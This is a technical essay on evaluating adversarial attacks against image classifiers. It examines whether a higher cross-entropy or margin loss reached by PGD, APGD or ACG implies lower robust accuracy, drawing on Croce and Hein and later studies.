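Croce and Hein's printed algorithm returns x_max, the point with the highest loss, which may not be an adversarial example when the loss is cross-entropy. Suppose a run visits two points on a three-class problem. At the first, the correct class has probability 0.45 and the wrong classes have 0.50 and 0.05, so the network misclassifies the image and the cross-entropy is 0.80. At the second, the probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the network classifies the image correctly but the cross-entropy is 0.92. An evaluator who tests only x_max will count the image as robust, even though the attack had already succeeded at the first point.

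Torchattacks, a Python library of attacks, avoids this in its version of APGD by storing the highest-loss point in one variable and the latest misclassified point in another. The search returns to the highest-loss point when it halves the step size, but the attack counts as successful if any point in the run is misclassified. With the margin loss, the separate record would not change robust accuracy. That loss is positive exactly when the network is wrong, so if any visited point is misclassified, the highest-loss point is too.

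Separate storage matters when measuring attained loss. By default, Torchattacks returns the latest misclassified point if the attack found one, and otherwise the original image. Computing the loss on these returned images would understate the loss the attack attained, especially for images it failed to break. A comparison of attained losses needs the highest-loss points and their losses, which the library can optionally return instead.

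*Indicators of Attack Failure* reports the same behaviour in AutoAttack and notes that it can spoil tests in which an evaluator crafts images on one network and tries them on another. An image that failed on the first network might have fooled the second, but the evaluator gets back only the original. It also found that the ordinary PGD attacks in four popular libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, were open to silent successes because they returned the last point of the run.

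The Torchattacks version also differs from the published APGD in smaller ways. It halves the step when exactly 75% of the updates raised the loss, whereas the published rule keeps it. In a 100-step run, this matters only at iteration 57, which ends a period of 16 updates, so 12 rises are exactly 75%. In the Torchattacks version, the no-improvement condition also can't take effect at the first checkpoint. In the first period, the code compares the loss after the first update with zero instead of the starting loss, so with cross-entropy that update always counts as a rise.

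Rounding has a larger effect on short runs. The library defaults to 10 steps, and its rounding puts checkpoints after step 2 and every step after that, whereas the published formula would put them at steps 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. The default also makes the exploration stage much shorter than in Croce and Hein's 100-step runs. Such discrepancies are not limited to APGD. The AttackBench benchmark, which tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, found some that were sub-optimal and some that returned incorrect results.

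## Why should a higher loss mean a stronger attack?

Suppose PGD and APGD attack the same image on the same ten-class network, and PGD attains a cross-entropy of 1.2 while APGD attains 1.5. Most evaluators would expect APGD to be the stronger attack. That inference combines three claims:

1. APGD came closer to the highest loss in the feasible set.
2. An attack that comes closer to the highest loss is more likely to make the network misclassify the image.
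3. An attack with a higher average loss over a test set fools the network on more images.

A higher attained loss shows that the search got closer to the maximum, but it doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, because the loss is only a proxy for misclassification.

### Every feasible point gives a lower bound

Let L* be the highest value of the loss in the feasible set S. Every point x′ in S satisfies

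L(x′) ≤ L*

An attack's attained loss is the loss at one such point, so it is a lower bound on L*. In the example, 1.2 < 1.5 ≤ L*, so APGD's loss is 0.3 closer to the maximum than PGD's, although nobody knows how far either is from it. The argument holds for any network and any search method, even one that picks points at random.

Both attacks must maximize the same loss for the same network and image, over the same feasible set S. Their final points must also lie in S, since a point slightly outside the perturbation limit can have a loss above L*. The bound also holds for averages, because the average of several lower bounds is a lower bound on the average maximum. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, proves a version for whole data distributions, showing that moving every data point by at most ε can't raise the average loss above the average worst-case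 loss.

A lower bound doesn't limit how high the maximum can be, so if APGD attains a loss of 1.5, the maximum could be 1.51 or 9. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a chapter of an online tutorial, lists two other ways to approach the inner maximisation. Exact combinatorial optimisation finds L* itself, and convex relaxation gives a provable upper bound. If a relaxation proved that L* is at most 1.6, APGD's 1.5 would be close to the best possible.

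### What cross-entropy reveals about the prediction

Cross-entropy is −ln p_y, so a loss value fixes the probability of the correct class and nothing else. Two thresholds follow.

If the loss is below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the correct class has more than half the probability, so no other class can match it and the prediction is correct. Zhang, Huang and Xu (2019), in *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples*, prove this and use it to show that if the loss stays below such a threshold throughout the neighbourhood of an image, the neighbourhood contains no adversarial example. If an attack attains only a loss below ln 2, that is weaker evidence that there is no adversarial example, since a better search might find a loss above ln 2.

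If the loss is above ln K, where K is the number of classes, the correct class has a probability below 1/K. The K − 1 wrong classes then have an average probability above 1/K, so at least one of them is more probable than the correct class, and the prediction is wrong.

Between the thresholds, the correct class has a probability between 1/K and 1/2, and the prediction can be correct or wrong. It is correct if the wrong classes share the remaining probability equally, because each then gets less than 1/K, but wrong if one class gets all of it, because that class then has more than half. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) derive the same ranges in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, with correct predictions having any cross-entropy from 0 up to ln K and errors starting at ln 2.

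| Number of classes K | Correct for certain below | Wrong for certain above (ln K) | Width of the undecided range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.693 | 2.303 | 1.609 |
| 100 | 0.693 | 4.605 | 3.912 |
| 1,000 | 0.693 | 6.908 | 6.215 |

The losses of 1.2 and 1.5 in the example both fall in the undecided range for ten classes, so they don't show whether either attack fooled the network.

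The thresholds also limit when the attack with the higher loss can do worse on an image. For that to happen, the attack with the lower loss must have succeeded, so its loss is at least ln 2, and the attack with the higher loss must have failed, so its loss is at most ln K. Both losses must therefore lie in the undecided range between ln 2 and ln K. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) reports such a pair on CIFAR-10, with a correct prediction at a loss of 1.196 and an error at 1.057. If either loss is outside this range, the attack with the higher loss does at least as well.

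Even inside the range, a higher loss makes the condition for a correct prediction stricter. The prediction is correct only if every wrong class has a probability below p_y, so the remaining probability, 1 − p_y, must be spread over more than (1 − p_y)/p_y wrong classes. The table gives the smallest number of wrong classes that meets this condition.

| Cross-entropy | Probability of correct class | Wrong classes needed for a correct prediction |
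|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 36.8% | 2 |
| 1.5 | 22.3% | 4 |
| 2.0 | 13.5% | 7 |
| 2.25 | 10.5% | 9 |
| 2.5 | 8.2% | 12 |

A ten-class network has only nine wrong classes, so a correct prediction at a loss of 2.25 requires all nine to share the remaining probability, and at 2.5 a correct prediction is impossible. With 1,000 classes, a correct prediction at a loss of 5 requires at least 148 wrong classes to share the remaining probability. Predictions this flat should be rare on a network that usually concentrates its probability on a few classes, so a higher cross-entropy is good evidence that the attack succeeded. The evidence is weaker if the network spreads its probability widely.

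### Two classes, and the margin loss

Let m be the margin loss. Cross-entropy can be written as

CE = ln(1 + sum of exp(z_i − z_y) over the wrong classes i)

The largest term in the sum is exp(m), and there are K − 1 terms, so

ln(1 + exp(m)) ≤ CE ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1) · exp(m))

With two classes the bounds coincide, and CE = ln(1 + exp(m)), so cross-entropy rises exactly when the margin does and passes ln 2 exactly when the prediction becomes wrong. For example, margins of −1, 0 and 1 give cross-entropies of 0.313, 0.693 and 1.313. If PGD fools a two-class network and APGD attains a higher cross-entropy on the same image, APGD must have fooled it too.

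With more than two classes, a given cross-entropy only narrows the margin to a range of width ln(K − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for 1,000. On a ten-class network, the margin could be between −0.95 and 1.25 at a loss of 1.5, and between −1.36 and 0.84 at a loss of 1.2. These ranges overlap so much that a higher loss doesn't guarantee a larger margin. But when one wrong class is far ahead of the others, its term dominates the sum, and cross-entropy behaves almost as it does with two classes.

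With any number of classes, the sign of the margin loss determines whether the image is misclassified. Its size doesn't affect the error count. Margins of 0.1 and 5 each count as one error, and margins of −0.1 and −5 are both failed attacks. On a single image, a higher margin loss therefore never gives a worse result, but it often gives the same one.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, call a loss consistent if higher values result in strictly stronger attacks. They warn that with an inconsistent loss, an attack may fail even if its optimiser is guaranteed to find the maximum. They broke thirteen published defences, and for five of them they list choosing a consistent loss as a lesson. Cross-entropy with three or more classes is inconsistent, because the input that maximises it can be classified correctly even when an adversarial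 example exists. The margin loss avoids that failure, but a higher margin doesn't always mean a strictly stronger attack, since a margin of 5 is no more of an error than a margin of 0.1.

### From one image to a test set

If APGD attains a margin at least as high as PGD's on every image, it fools the network on every image that PGD does, so robust accuracy under APGD can't be higher than under PGD. Comparisons of attacks usually report the average loss over many images, but a higher average doesn't guarantee this, because large increases on some images can outweigh decreases on others.

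The assumption behind the averaged comparison can be stated exactly. For any threshold t, let A(t) and P(t) be the shares of images on which APGD and PGD attain a margin above t. Then

average margin under APGD − average margin under PGD = ∫ [A(t) − P(t)] dt

where the integral runs over all thresholds. Leaving ties aside, the difference in error rates is A(0) − P(0). The average adds up the differences at every threshold, while the error rate depends only on the one at zero. Inferring more errors from a higher average therefore assumes that the difference at zero has the same sign as the total.

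A higher loss is a reasonable sign of a stronger attack if the better optimiser raises the loss a little on most images, because some of them will be close to the decision boundary. It is a poor sign if the increase comes mainly from images that both attacks already misclassify, or from images that remain far from the boundary.

Averaged cross-entropy does put a ceiling on the number of errors. Every error has a loss of at least ln 2 and no loss is negative, so

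share of errors ≤ average cross-entropy / ln 2

If 60% of the highest-loss points an attack finds are misclassified, the average cross-entropy over all of those points must be at least 0.6 × ln 2 ≈ 0.416. But a high average doesn't guarantee any errors. With ten classes, it could be 2.2 even if every point is classified correctly.

Le and colleagues prove that no ordinary surrogate loss can remove this problem. They show that a loss's average always ranks models in the same order as their error rates only if the loss is the 0-1 loss multiplied by a positive constant, plus an optional constant for each class. Their theorem is about ranking models, but the same reasoning applies to attacks. If the loss varies among correct predictions, a large enough difference there can outweigh a few errors. The same can happen if it varies among errors. A loss that avoids both has to be flat everywhere except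 at the decision boundary, like the 0-1 loss, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

### When optimal attacks on the loss are optimal for the error

A large body of theory covers when minimising a surrogate loss also minimises classification error. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) points out that this theory's conclusions don't transfer directly to attacks, because training minimises the loss over the model's weights while an attacker maximises it over inputs. Frank's paper includes a result about the attacker's problem for two classes.

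In this setting, a classifier gives each input a score f and predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 otherwise. The loss is φ(f) for inputs from class +1 and φ(−f) for inputs from class −1, where φ(a) = ln(1 + exp(−a)) for cross-entropy. The attacker moves every data point by at most ε, which changes the distributions of the two classes. The best possible classifier is then chosen for the new distributions. An optimal attack makes this classifier's average loss as high as possible.

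Frank proves that any attack that is optimal for the surrogate loss in this sense is also optimal for classification error. The theorem has these conditions:

- There are two classes, and the responding classifier can be any measurable function, not just one that a particular network could represent.
- The loss φ is continuous, never increases as its argument grows, and approaches zero for confident correct predictions.
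- Without an attacker, minimising the average loss also minimises the error, whatever the data distribution. The proof relies on this property. A convex loss has it if and only if it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there, and for cross-entropy the slope is −1/2.

One of Frank's examples has two classes on a line, each normally distributed with the same spread. If the means are 0 and 2, the standard deviation is 2 and ε = 0.5, the optimal attack moves every point 0.5 towards the other class, so the means become 0.5 and 1.5. This shift maximises both the surrogate loss and the error of the best responding classifier.

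This gives some theoretical support for attacking through a loss, but it doesn't help much in comparing PGD with APGD. The theorem covers only exactly optimal attacks, and neither algorithm is guaranteed to find one. It also concerns the best response to an attack, whereas an evaluator tests one trained network with fixed weights. For a fixed two-class network, the formula CE = ln(1 + exp(m)) is more useful because it lets us compare any two points, not just optimal ones. Neither result covers the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

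### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison of attained losses should keep the following the same for both attacks:

- the network, including any processing of the input
- the test images and their correct classes
- the loss function
- the feasible set, with a check that every final point lies inside it
- the rule for choosing which point to score, which should be the one with the highest loss in the run
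- the amount of computation

The scoring rule matters because an attack may stop perturbing an image once the network misclassifies it. Such an attack will attain a lower loss than one that keeps increasing the loss, although both have succeeded.

Equal computation matters because the best loss found so far never falls as a run continues. If APGD takes 1,000 steps and PGD takes 100, a higher loss for APGD still proves that it found a better point. But the extra steps might explain the whole difference, so the result is weak evidence about which algorithm is better. The count should include every gradient the attack computes. Ten restarts of 100 steps use as much computation as one run of 1,000 steps, and trying seven step sizes and keeping the best result counts as seven runs. An iteration takes about the same computation in PGD and APGD, and Croce and Hein gave both the same number of iterations.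 If the attacks start from random points, repeating them several times helps to separate a real difference from luck.

Values of different losses are not comparable, even on the same network. The logits (1.2, 1.5, 0.1) from the first worked example gave a cross-entropy of 0.99 and a margin loss of 0.3. An attack that attains 0.99 on cross-entropy is not necessarily stronger than one that attains 0.3 on the margin loss, since both may have found the input that produced these logits. An evaluator can score both attacks with one loss, but this favours the attack that maximised it, so robust accuracy is a better basis for comparison.

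Attained losses on different models are not comparable either. As Croce and Hein note, multiplying all of a network's logits by a positive constant changes the cross-entropy but none of the predictions. With a factor of 10, the logits above become (12, 15, 1) and the cross-entropy rises from 0.99 to 3.05, but the two networks have the same true robust accuracy.

The problem goes beyond scale. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives an example in which two classes have identical distributions and an attacker can move any data point to any other. A classifier that scores every input 0 has an error rate of 50% and an average cross-entropy of 0.693. Another classifier scores one point 0.01 and all the others −0.01. The attacker can make all of its predictions wrong, but its worst-case average cross-entropy is only 0.698.

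Le and colleagues prove that a model with perfect robust accuracy can have a higher worst-case cross-entropy than one with almost no robust accuracy. They also compared a trained CIFAR-10 network with eight others under attack, and one of the eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the first.

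## Does APGD reach higher losses than PGD, and does accuracy fall with them?

Croce and Hein measured both attained loss and robust accuracy on four networks. APGD reached a higher cross-entropy than PGD at every iteration budget, and almost always reduced robust accuracy further. Comparisons on many more networks report only accuracy, so they show how often APGD is the stronger attack, but not whether its higher loss is the reason.

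### Loss and accuracy on four networks

Two of the four networks came from Mądry and colleagues, and the other two were trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises a network when its output changes within the feasible set. Each pair had one classifier for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein attacked 1,000 test images on each network under an l-infinity limit. PGD ran for 1,000 iterations at each of seven fixed step sizes: 2ε, ε, ε/2, ε/4, ε/10, ε/25 and ε/100. APGD ran with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. PGD used the same momentum as APGD, so the attacks differed only in their step sizes and in APGD's returns to its best point.

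Croce and Hein plotted the highest average cross-entropy reached so far and the share of images the attack had not yet broken. APGD reached the highest loss on all four networks at every budget. PGD's loss levelled off at a lower value, whichever step size it used.

The accuracy result is slightly less clear. Croce and Hein write in the text that APGD always had the lowest robust accuracy, but in the figure caption they write "almost always". If the caption is right, in at least one case APGD reached a higher average loss but PGD broke at least as many images. That would show that a higher average cross-entropy doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, even on networks where PGD works well. The exception may have been tiny, since one image in 1,000 changes robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

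Croce and Hein repeated the test with PGD without momentum. On MNIST, it reached much lower losses than PGD with momentum and left robust accuracy higher. Loss and accuracy therefore ranked all three attacks in the same order on MNIST, with APGD first and PGD without momentum last. This makes it less likely that the agreement is specific to APGD's step-size rule.

This is good evidence that a higher loss usually goes with a stronger attack on networks like these. But all four networks had some form of adversarial training, and four are too few to show how often the rule fails.

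### Accuracy on 43 networks

The wider comparison covered 43 networks with defences against l-infinity attacks. Croce and Hein ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had five restarts of 100 iterations. They repeated the comparison with cross-entropy, the margin loss and the DLR loss.

| Loss | Networks on which APGD beat all six PGD versions | Average robust accuracy under APGD | Under PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | Under PGD with momentum, step 2ε | Under the best PGD version for each network |
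|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.00% | 54.84% | 54.70% | 53.64% |
| Margin | 37 of 43 | 49.46% | 50.42% | 50.25% | 49.27% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 48.53% | 50.47% | 49.47% | 48.76% |

The count of 32 for cross-entropy includes two ties, so APGD won outright on 30. Of these 30 wins, 27 were by less than one percentage point.

Croce and Hein compared APGD's averages with those of PGD with momentum and a step of ε/4, because that version most often did best. APGD led it by 0.84 points with cross-entropy, 0.96 with the margin loss and 1.94 with DLR. APGD's lead looks less secure in the last two columns, which average their results for the individual networks. A step of 2ε gives PGD a lower average than ε/4 with all three losses, and cuts APGD's lead with DLR to 0.94 points. Running all six versions and keeping the best one for each network would beat APGD on average with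 cross-entropy and the margin loss. But running all six takes six times as much computation, and APGD needs no choice of step size.

Changing the loss affected robust accuracy more than changing the optimiser did. Switching APGD from cross-entropy to the margin loss lowered average robust accuracy by 4.54 points, and switching it from cross-entropy to DLR lowered it by 5.47 points. Although PGD is the weaker optimiser, average robust accuracy was 3.53 points lower under PGD with DLR and a step of ε/4 than under APGD with cross-entropy.

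Three of the 43 networks account for about three quarters of this 4.54-point effect. On one of them, robust accuracy was 85.58% under APGD with cross-entropy and less than 0.2% with the margin loss. Switching from cross-entropy to the margin loss changed robust accuracy by less than two points on 33 of the networks, and on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy lowered it by about one point more than the margin loss did.

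The optimiser hardly mattered with l2 limits. Croce and Hein ran the same comparison on six networks, and APGD was within 0.05 points of the best PGD version for every loss.

### Where a large fixed step won

With cross-entropy, PGD beat APGD on 11 networks. The difference was less than 0.1 points on five of them and between 2.2 and 6.8 points on the other six. The table compares two of those six with a network trained by ordinary adversarial training. All three networks classify CIFAR-10 images, and the perturbation limit is 8/255.

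| Defence | PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | PGD without momentum, step 2ε | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 44.81% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Feature scattering | 66.50% | 57.31% | 62.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.48% | 62.52% | 69.36% |

Feature scattering and adversarial interpolation training are variants of adversarial training that create their training examples differently. On both, PGD with a step of 2ε beat PGD with a step of ε/4 by about nine points, whereas on the ordinary network it was the weakest of the three attacks. APGD starts with a step of 2ε and then reduces it, which may explain why its results on these two defences lie between those of the fixed steps. The pattern fits Croce and Hein's suggestion that PGD with very large steps works as a partly random search.

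That explanation doesn't fit all six cases. On an MNIST defence that maps the network's features through a kernel, APGD left 23.83% robust accuracy, while the six PGD versions left between 20.23% and 20.61%. Even PGD with the smallest fixed step did better than APGD there, so PGD's advantage can't come from large steps.

PGD beat APGD on the two CIFAR-10 defences, but both attacks were weak there. AutoAttack reduced the defences' robust accuracy to 36.64% and 36.45%, while PGD's best results were more than 20 points higher. An evaluator who relied on either PGD or APGD with cross-entropy would have greatly overestimated both defences' robustness.

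Croce and Hein don't report the attained losses for these networks, and the accuracies alone don't show which attack reached the higher loss. If PGD did, the exceptions only show that APGD is sometimes the worse optimiser, and a higher loss still went with a stronger attack. If APGD did, they would be counterexamples to the inference from a higher loss to a stronger attack.

### A conflicting result

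*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* argues that PGD is often stronger than APGD. Its comparison used cross-entropy loss on seven CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. PGD ran once for up to 500 steps of size ε/4, and APGD ran five times for 100 iterations each. Robust accuracy was lower under PGD on five of the seven networks.

On four of those five, PGD's lead was between 7.3 and 11.5 points, far more than Croce and Hein found with the same step size on any network. One of the four, a CIFAR-10 network whose training used extra unlabelled images, appears in both papers:

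| Attack with cross-entropy | Robust accuracy in *Stop Walking in Circles!* | Robust accuracy in Croce and Hein |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, step ε/4 | 62.02% | 61.86% |
| APGD, five restarts of 100 iterations | 69.35% | 61.47% |

The PGD results agree closely, but the APGD results differ by almost eight points. Random starting points are unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the APGD run probably had an error or differed from the original set-up. The same problem may have affected the other three networks with large gaps. On the remaining three networks, the attacks were within 1.3 points of each other, and APGD was the stronger attack on two.

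*Stop Walking in Circles!* also calls the original comparison not completely fair, because an evaluator could spend the steps that PGD wastes in a cycle on a new starting point. The objection is reasonable, but in the paper's own experiments, jumping to a new random point after each cycle lowered PGD's robust accuracy by at most 0.34 points.

### Which images does each attack break?

Two attacks with similar robust accuracies may break different images. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *SDM* for an adversarially trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. PGD broke less than 0.03% of images that APGD missed, while APGD broke 0.73% that PGD missed.

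APGD therefore broke almost everything that PGD did, and a little more, as one would expect if it searched the same region more thoroughly. PGD overlapped much less with C&W, an attack that Carlini and Wagner designed around a different objective. C&W broke 1.57% of images that PGD missed, and PGD broke 1.84% that C&W missed. The objective seems to affect which images an attack can break, while a better optimiser mostly adds to the same set.

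However, the experiment doesn't isolate APGD's step-size rule. Liu and colleagues gave PGD one run of 500 steps and APGD ten restarts of 50 steps each. The total computation was the same, but APGD's extra starting points may account for some or all of the additional 0.73%.

The same confound affects their larger comparison, in which APGD's success rate was 0.37 to 1.63 points higher than PGD's across all 48 combinations of network, dataset, defence and norm. Half of the combinations used an l2 limit, where Croce and Hein had found almost no difference when both attacks had five restarts. The l2 limit was also twice as large as Croce and Hein's for CIFAR-10, which could also explain why the results differ.

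Restarts can also hurt APGD when the iteration budget is very small. Liu and colleagues found APGD clearly inadequate at 20 total iterations or fewer, but they split those iterations among five restarts. Even with 20 iterations, each run had only four steps, which leaves almost no time for large steps followed by small ones. In Croce and Hein's test, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with a single run of 25 iterations.

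### Changing the direction as well

Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) shares APGD's step-size rule, so the two attacks differ mainly in direction. APGD takes its direction from the current gradient g^(k), whereas ACG follows the sign of

s^(k) = g^(k) + β^(k) · s^(k−1)

where s^(k−1) is the previous direction. With y = g^(k−1) − g^(k), the change in the gradient, the coefficient is

β^(k) = −(g^(k) · y) / (s^(k−1) · y)

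The dots between vectors denote inner products. A large β makes ACG continue in its previous direction, and a negative β subtracts part of that direction, so ACG can move in a different direction from the current gradient.

Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with APGD on 64 networks from RobustBench, using five restarts of 100 iterations. With the margin loss, ACG had a higher success rate on 63 of them. The exception was a CIFAR-100 network, where APGD succeeded on 68.74% of images and ACG on 68.52%. With the DLR loss, ACG had a higher success rate on all 64. The attacks took about the same time per iteration, so extra computation can't explain the difference. On about three quarters of the networks, one ACG run did at least as well as five APGD runs.

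It is less clear whether ACG also attained higher losses on average. Yamamura and colleagues plotted the best loss found so far, averaged over 10,000 images, and report that ACG was still improving noticeably at the end of a run, whereas APGD had almost stopped. They give no final values and don't say that ACG finished higher.

The sign of the margin loss shows whether an image is misclassified, so ACG must have reached a higher margin loss than APGD on any image that only ACG broke. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 networks, only ACG broke 0.68% of images, and only APGD broke 0.06%. On the other 99.26%, both attacks succeeded or both failed, so the outcomes don't show which reached the higher loss. Those images could easily determine which attack has the higher average loss.

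The 0.68% of images also suggest how ACG gained its advantage. On 96.14% of them, the wrong class with the highest logit differed between the end of ACG's run and the end of APGD's. It differed on only about 6% of the images where both attacks succeeded or both failed. ACG seems to have broken the extra images by pushing them into another wrong class, while APGD kept pushing towards one it couldn't reach.

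### What the diversity analysis adds

To test whether ACG explores more widely, Yamamura and colleagues defined a diversity index for the last ten points an attack visited:

1. Choose a distance θ and connect every pair of points that are no more than θ apart.
2. Compute the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two neighbours of a point are also connected to each other.
3. Subtract it from 1, and average the result over all values of θ from 0 to the width of the feasible set.

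The index lies between 0 and 1 and is low when the points form tight groups. A run that jumps back and forth between two small regions therefore scores low, even though each jump is long.

They plotted the index for three networks, the one from each dataset with the largest difference in success rate. ACG's index was higher than APGD's, especially while the steps were large. On the only network where APGD beat ACG, ACG's index was lower and APGD's was higher than on two comparison networks. This fits the idea that diversity helps, but one network chosen because ACG did worse on it is weak evidence.

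A modified version of ACG gives better evidence. Yamamura and colleagues set β to zero whenever it was negative, as many conjugate gradient methods do, and left the rest of the attack unchanged. This made the search less diverse, and most of ACG's advantage disappeared. The table shows the share of all images that each attack made the network misclassify, on three CIFAR-10 networks with the margin loss.

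| Network | APGD | ACG without negative β | ACG |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-4 | 49.67% | 50.68% | 55.77% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 39.59% | 39.51% | 40.03% |
| PreActResNet-18 | 42.91% | 42.88% | 43.15% |

The change affected the directions themselves as well as their diversity, so it doesn't prove that diversity caused the extra successes. But it shows that the advantage depends on the moves that negative values of β allow. These results also suggest a limit to what a better step-size rule can achieve, since APGD and ACG use the same rule but still end up with different wrong classes on the images where their outcomes differ.

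In a 2024 follow-up, Yamamura and colleagues tested 30 networks, some of them among the earlier 64, with one run of 100 iterations starting from the original image. Robust accuracy was lower under ACG than under APGD on 27 networks with the margin loss and on 28 with DLR. All the exceptions used a defence that combines two classifiers. On those networks, APGD also generally beat ReACG, a version of ACG that makes larger moves between points. ReACG still broke some images that APGD missed, so running both attacks would give a lower robust accuracy than running either one alone.

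ReACG switched between wrong classes more often than ACG and was stronger on most networks in runs of 100 iterations. With 400 iterations, however, the original ACG was stronger on typical CIFAR networks. More switching is therefore not always better, and the ranking of two attacks may change with the number of iterations.

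## Can the loss be higher when the attack is no better?

In Croce and Hein's tests, APGD's higher loss almost always came with lower robust accuracy. Exceptions are possible because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the prediction also depends on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes. An attack can therefore raise the loss on an image without changing the prediction. The total loss over many images or pixels can also be higher for an attack that causes fewer errors, even when a higher loss on each one does indicate a stronger attack.

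### Two outputs for one image

Robey and colleagues compare two outputs that a network with K classes might give for altered versions of the same image. The first class is correct and δ is a small positive number:

p_A = (1/K + δ, 1/K − δ, 1/K, …, 1/K)

p_B = (0.5 − δ, 0.5 + δ, 0, …, 0)

With K = 10 and δ = 0.01, the numbers are as follows.

| Output | Correct class | Highest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | Prediction |
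|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | −0.10 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | +0.04 | Wrong |

Output A has three times the cross-entropy of output B, but only B is misclassified. An attack that keeps the point with the highest cross-entropy would return A and be counted as a failure. The margin loss correctly ranks B above A.

The gap grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes and a tiny δ, A's loss approaches 6.9 while B's stays near 0.7. Robey and colleagues conclude that the surrogate loss can be arbitrarily large on a correct prediction. For cross-entropy, this is possible only if the number of classes also grows without limit, since a correct prediction among K classes can't have a loss above ln K.

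### A perfect search that fails

Two invented outputs don't show that a network could produce both within one feasible set. Robey and colleagues therefore also work through a complete case, a linear classifier with two inputs and three classes. Its logits are

z = (−x_1·0 − x_2, −x_1, x_1) = (−x_2, −x_1, x_1)

The original input (0, −1) gives the logits (1, 0, 0), and the first class is correct. The attacker may add any change (a, b) with an l2 length of at most 0.8, so the logits become (1 − b, −a, a).

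Raising b lowers the correct logit. Moving a away from zero raises one wrong logit and lowers the other by the same amount. Cross-entropy is highest where

ln(exp(a) + exp(−a)) + b

is highest. For a given a, the best b is √(0.64 − a²), the largest the limit allows. The slope of the resulting expression in a is

tanh(a) − a / √(0.64 − a²)

The slope is negative for positive a, because tanh(a) is smaller than a and the square root is at most 0.8. By symmetry, it is positive for negative a, so the maximum is at a = 0 and b = 0.8. The table compares this point with one that pushes towards the third class.

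| Change (a, b) | Logits | Probabilities | Cross-entropy | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.38, 0.31, 0.31 | 0.97 | Correct |
| (0.566, 0.566) | (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) | 0.40, 0.15, 0.45 | 0.92 | Wrong |

The point in the first row is the exact maximum of cross-entropy over the feasible set, and the classifier still classifies it correctly. The point in the second row has a lower loss but is an adversarial example. Improving the step size or number of iterations would not help an attack that returns its highest-loss point, because the loss has only one peak, which lies on the correctly classified side of the decision boundary.

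The classifier makes a mistake wherever b + |a| > 1, which covers about 4.7% of the feasible set. An attacker who tried 100 random points from that set would find at least one adversarial example 99% of the time.

More optimisation can also turn a successful attack into a failed one. Suppose a run starts at (0.6, 0.45), where the classifier is wrong and the cross-entropy is 0.86. Small steps that increase the loss take it to (0, 0.8), where the loss is 0.97 and the prediction is correct. Unless the attack stores the misclassified points it passes through, it will return the correctly classified point.

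### How often does this happen on trained networks?

Liu and colleagues call such a point a high-loss non-adversarial example. The network still classifies it correctly, although another attack found an adversarial example with a lower cross-entropy for the same image. Their illustration is the CIFAR-10 pair that *Sequential Difference Maximization* first reported, in which the correct prediction has the higher loss. The probabilities show why the ranking fails:

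| Cross-entropy | Correct class | Highest wrong class | Other eight classes together | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.196 | 30.25% | 20.24% | 49.51% | −0.402 |
| 1.057 | 34.74% | 57.45% | 7.81% | +0.503 |

The attack took more probability from the correct class at the higher loss, but spread it over many other classes. At the lower loss, nearly all the probability it took went to one other class.

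To measure how common this is, Liu and colleagues adversarially trained six CIFAR-10 networks and looked for images where PGD failed but C&W, FAB or Jitter succeeded. FAB works directly on the decision boundary, and Jitter is another gradient-based attack. On a ResNet-18, C&W succeeded on 190 images where PGD failed, and PGD's cross-entropy on those images was on average 0.105 higher than C&W's. The table gives the number of such images for three of the networks, with PGD's average excess loss in brackets.

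| Network | C&W succeeded, PGD failed | FAB succeeded, PGD failed | Jitter succeeded, PGD failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 190 (0.105) | 213 (0.201) | 173 (0.107) |
| GoogLeNet | 192 (0.097) | 212 (0.182) | 180 (0.106) |
| VGG-19 | 202 (0.111) | 215 (0.202) | 192 (0.113) |

They put the incidence of high-loss non-adversarial examples at 1.5% to 3%. That figure includes every image in these groups, but a positive average difference doesn't show that PGD's loss was higher on each one. If PGD's loss were 0.25 higher on 100 of the 190 images and 0.056 lower on the other 90, the average difference would still be 0.105.

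Where PGD failed, its loss was at most ln 10, and where C&W succeeded, its loss was at least ln 2, so PGD's loss exceeded C&W's by at most 1.61 on any one image. These differences add up to about 20 over the 190 images, so at least 13 of them must be positive. The number of high-loss non-adversarial examples on the ResNet-18 is therefore between 13 and 190. The small average excess could come from modest excesses on many images or large ones on a few.

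A second comparison also found a higher average loss for the attack that failed. Liu and colleagues designed an attack called SDM around a different loss. On a ResNet-34, SDM broke some images that PGD missed, amounting to 2.24% of the whole dataset. The average cross-entropy on those images was 1.19 under PGD and 1.03 under SDM.

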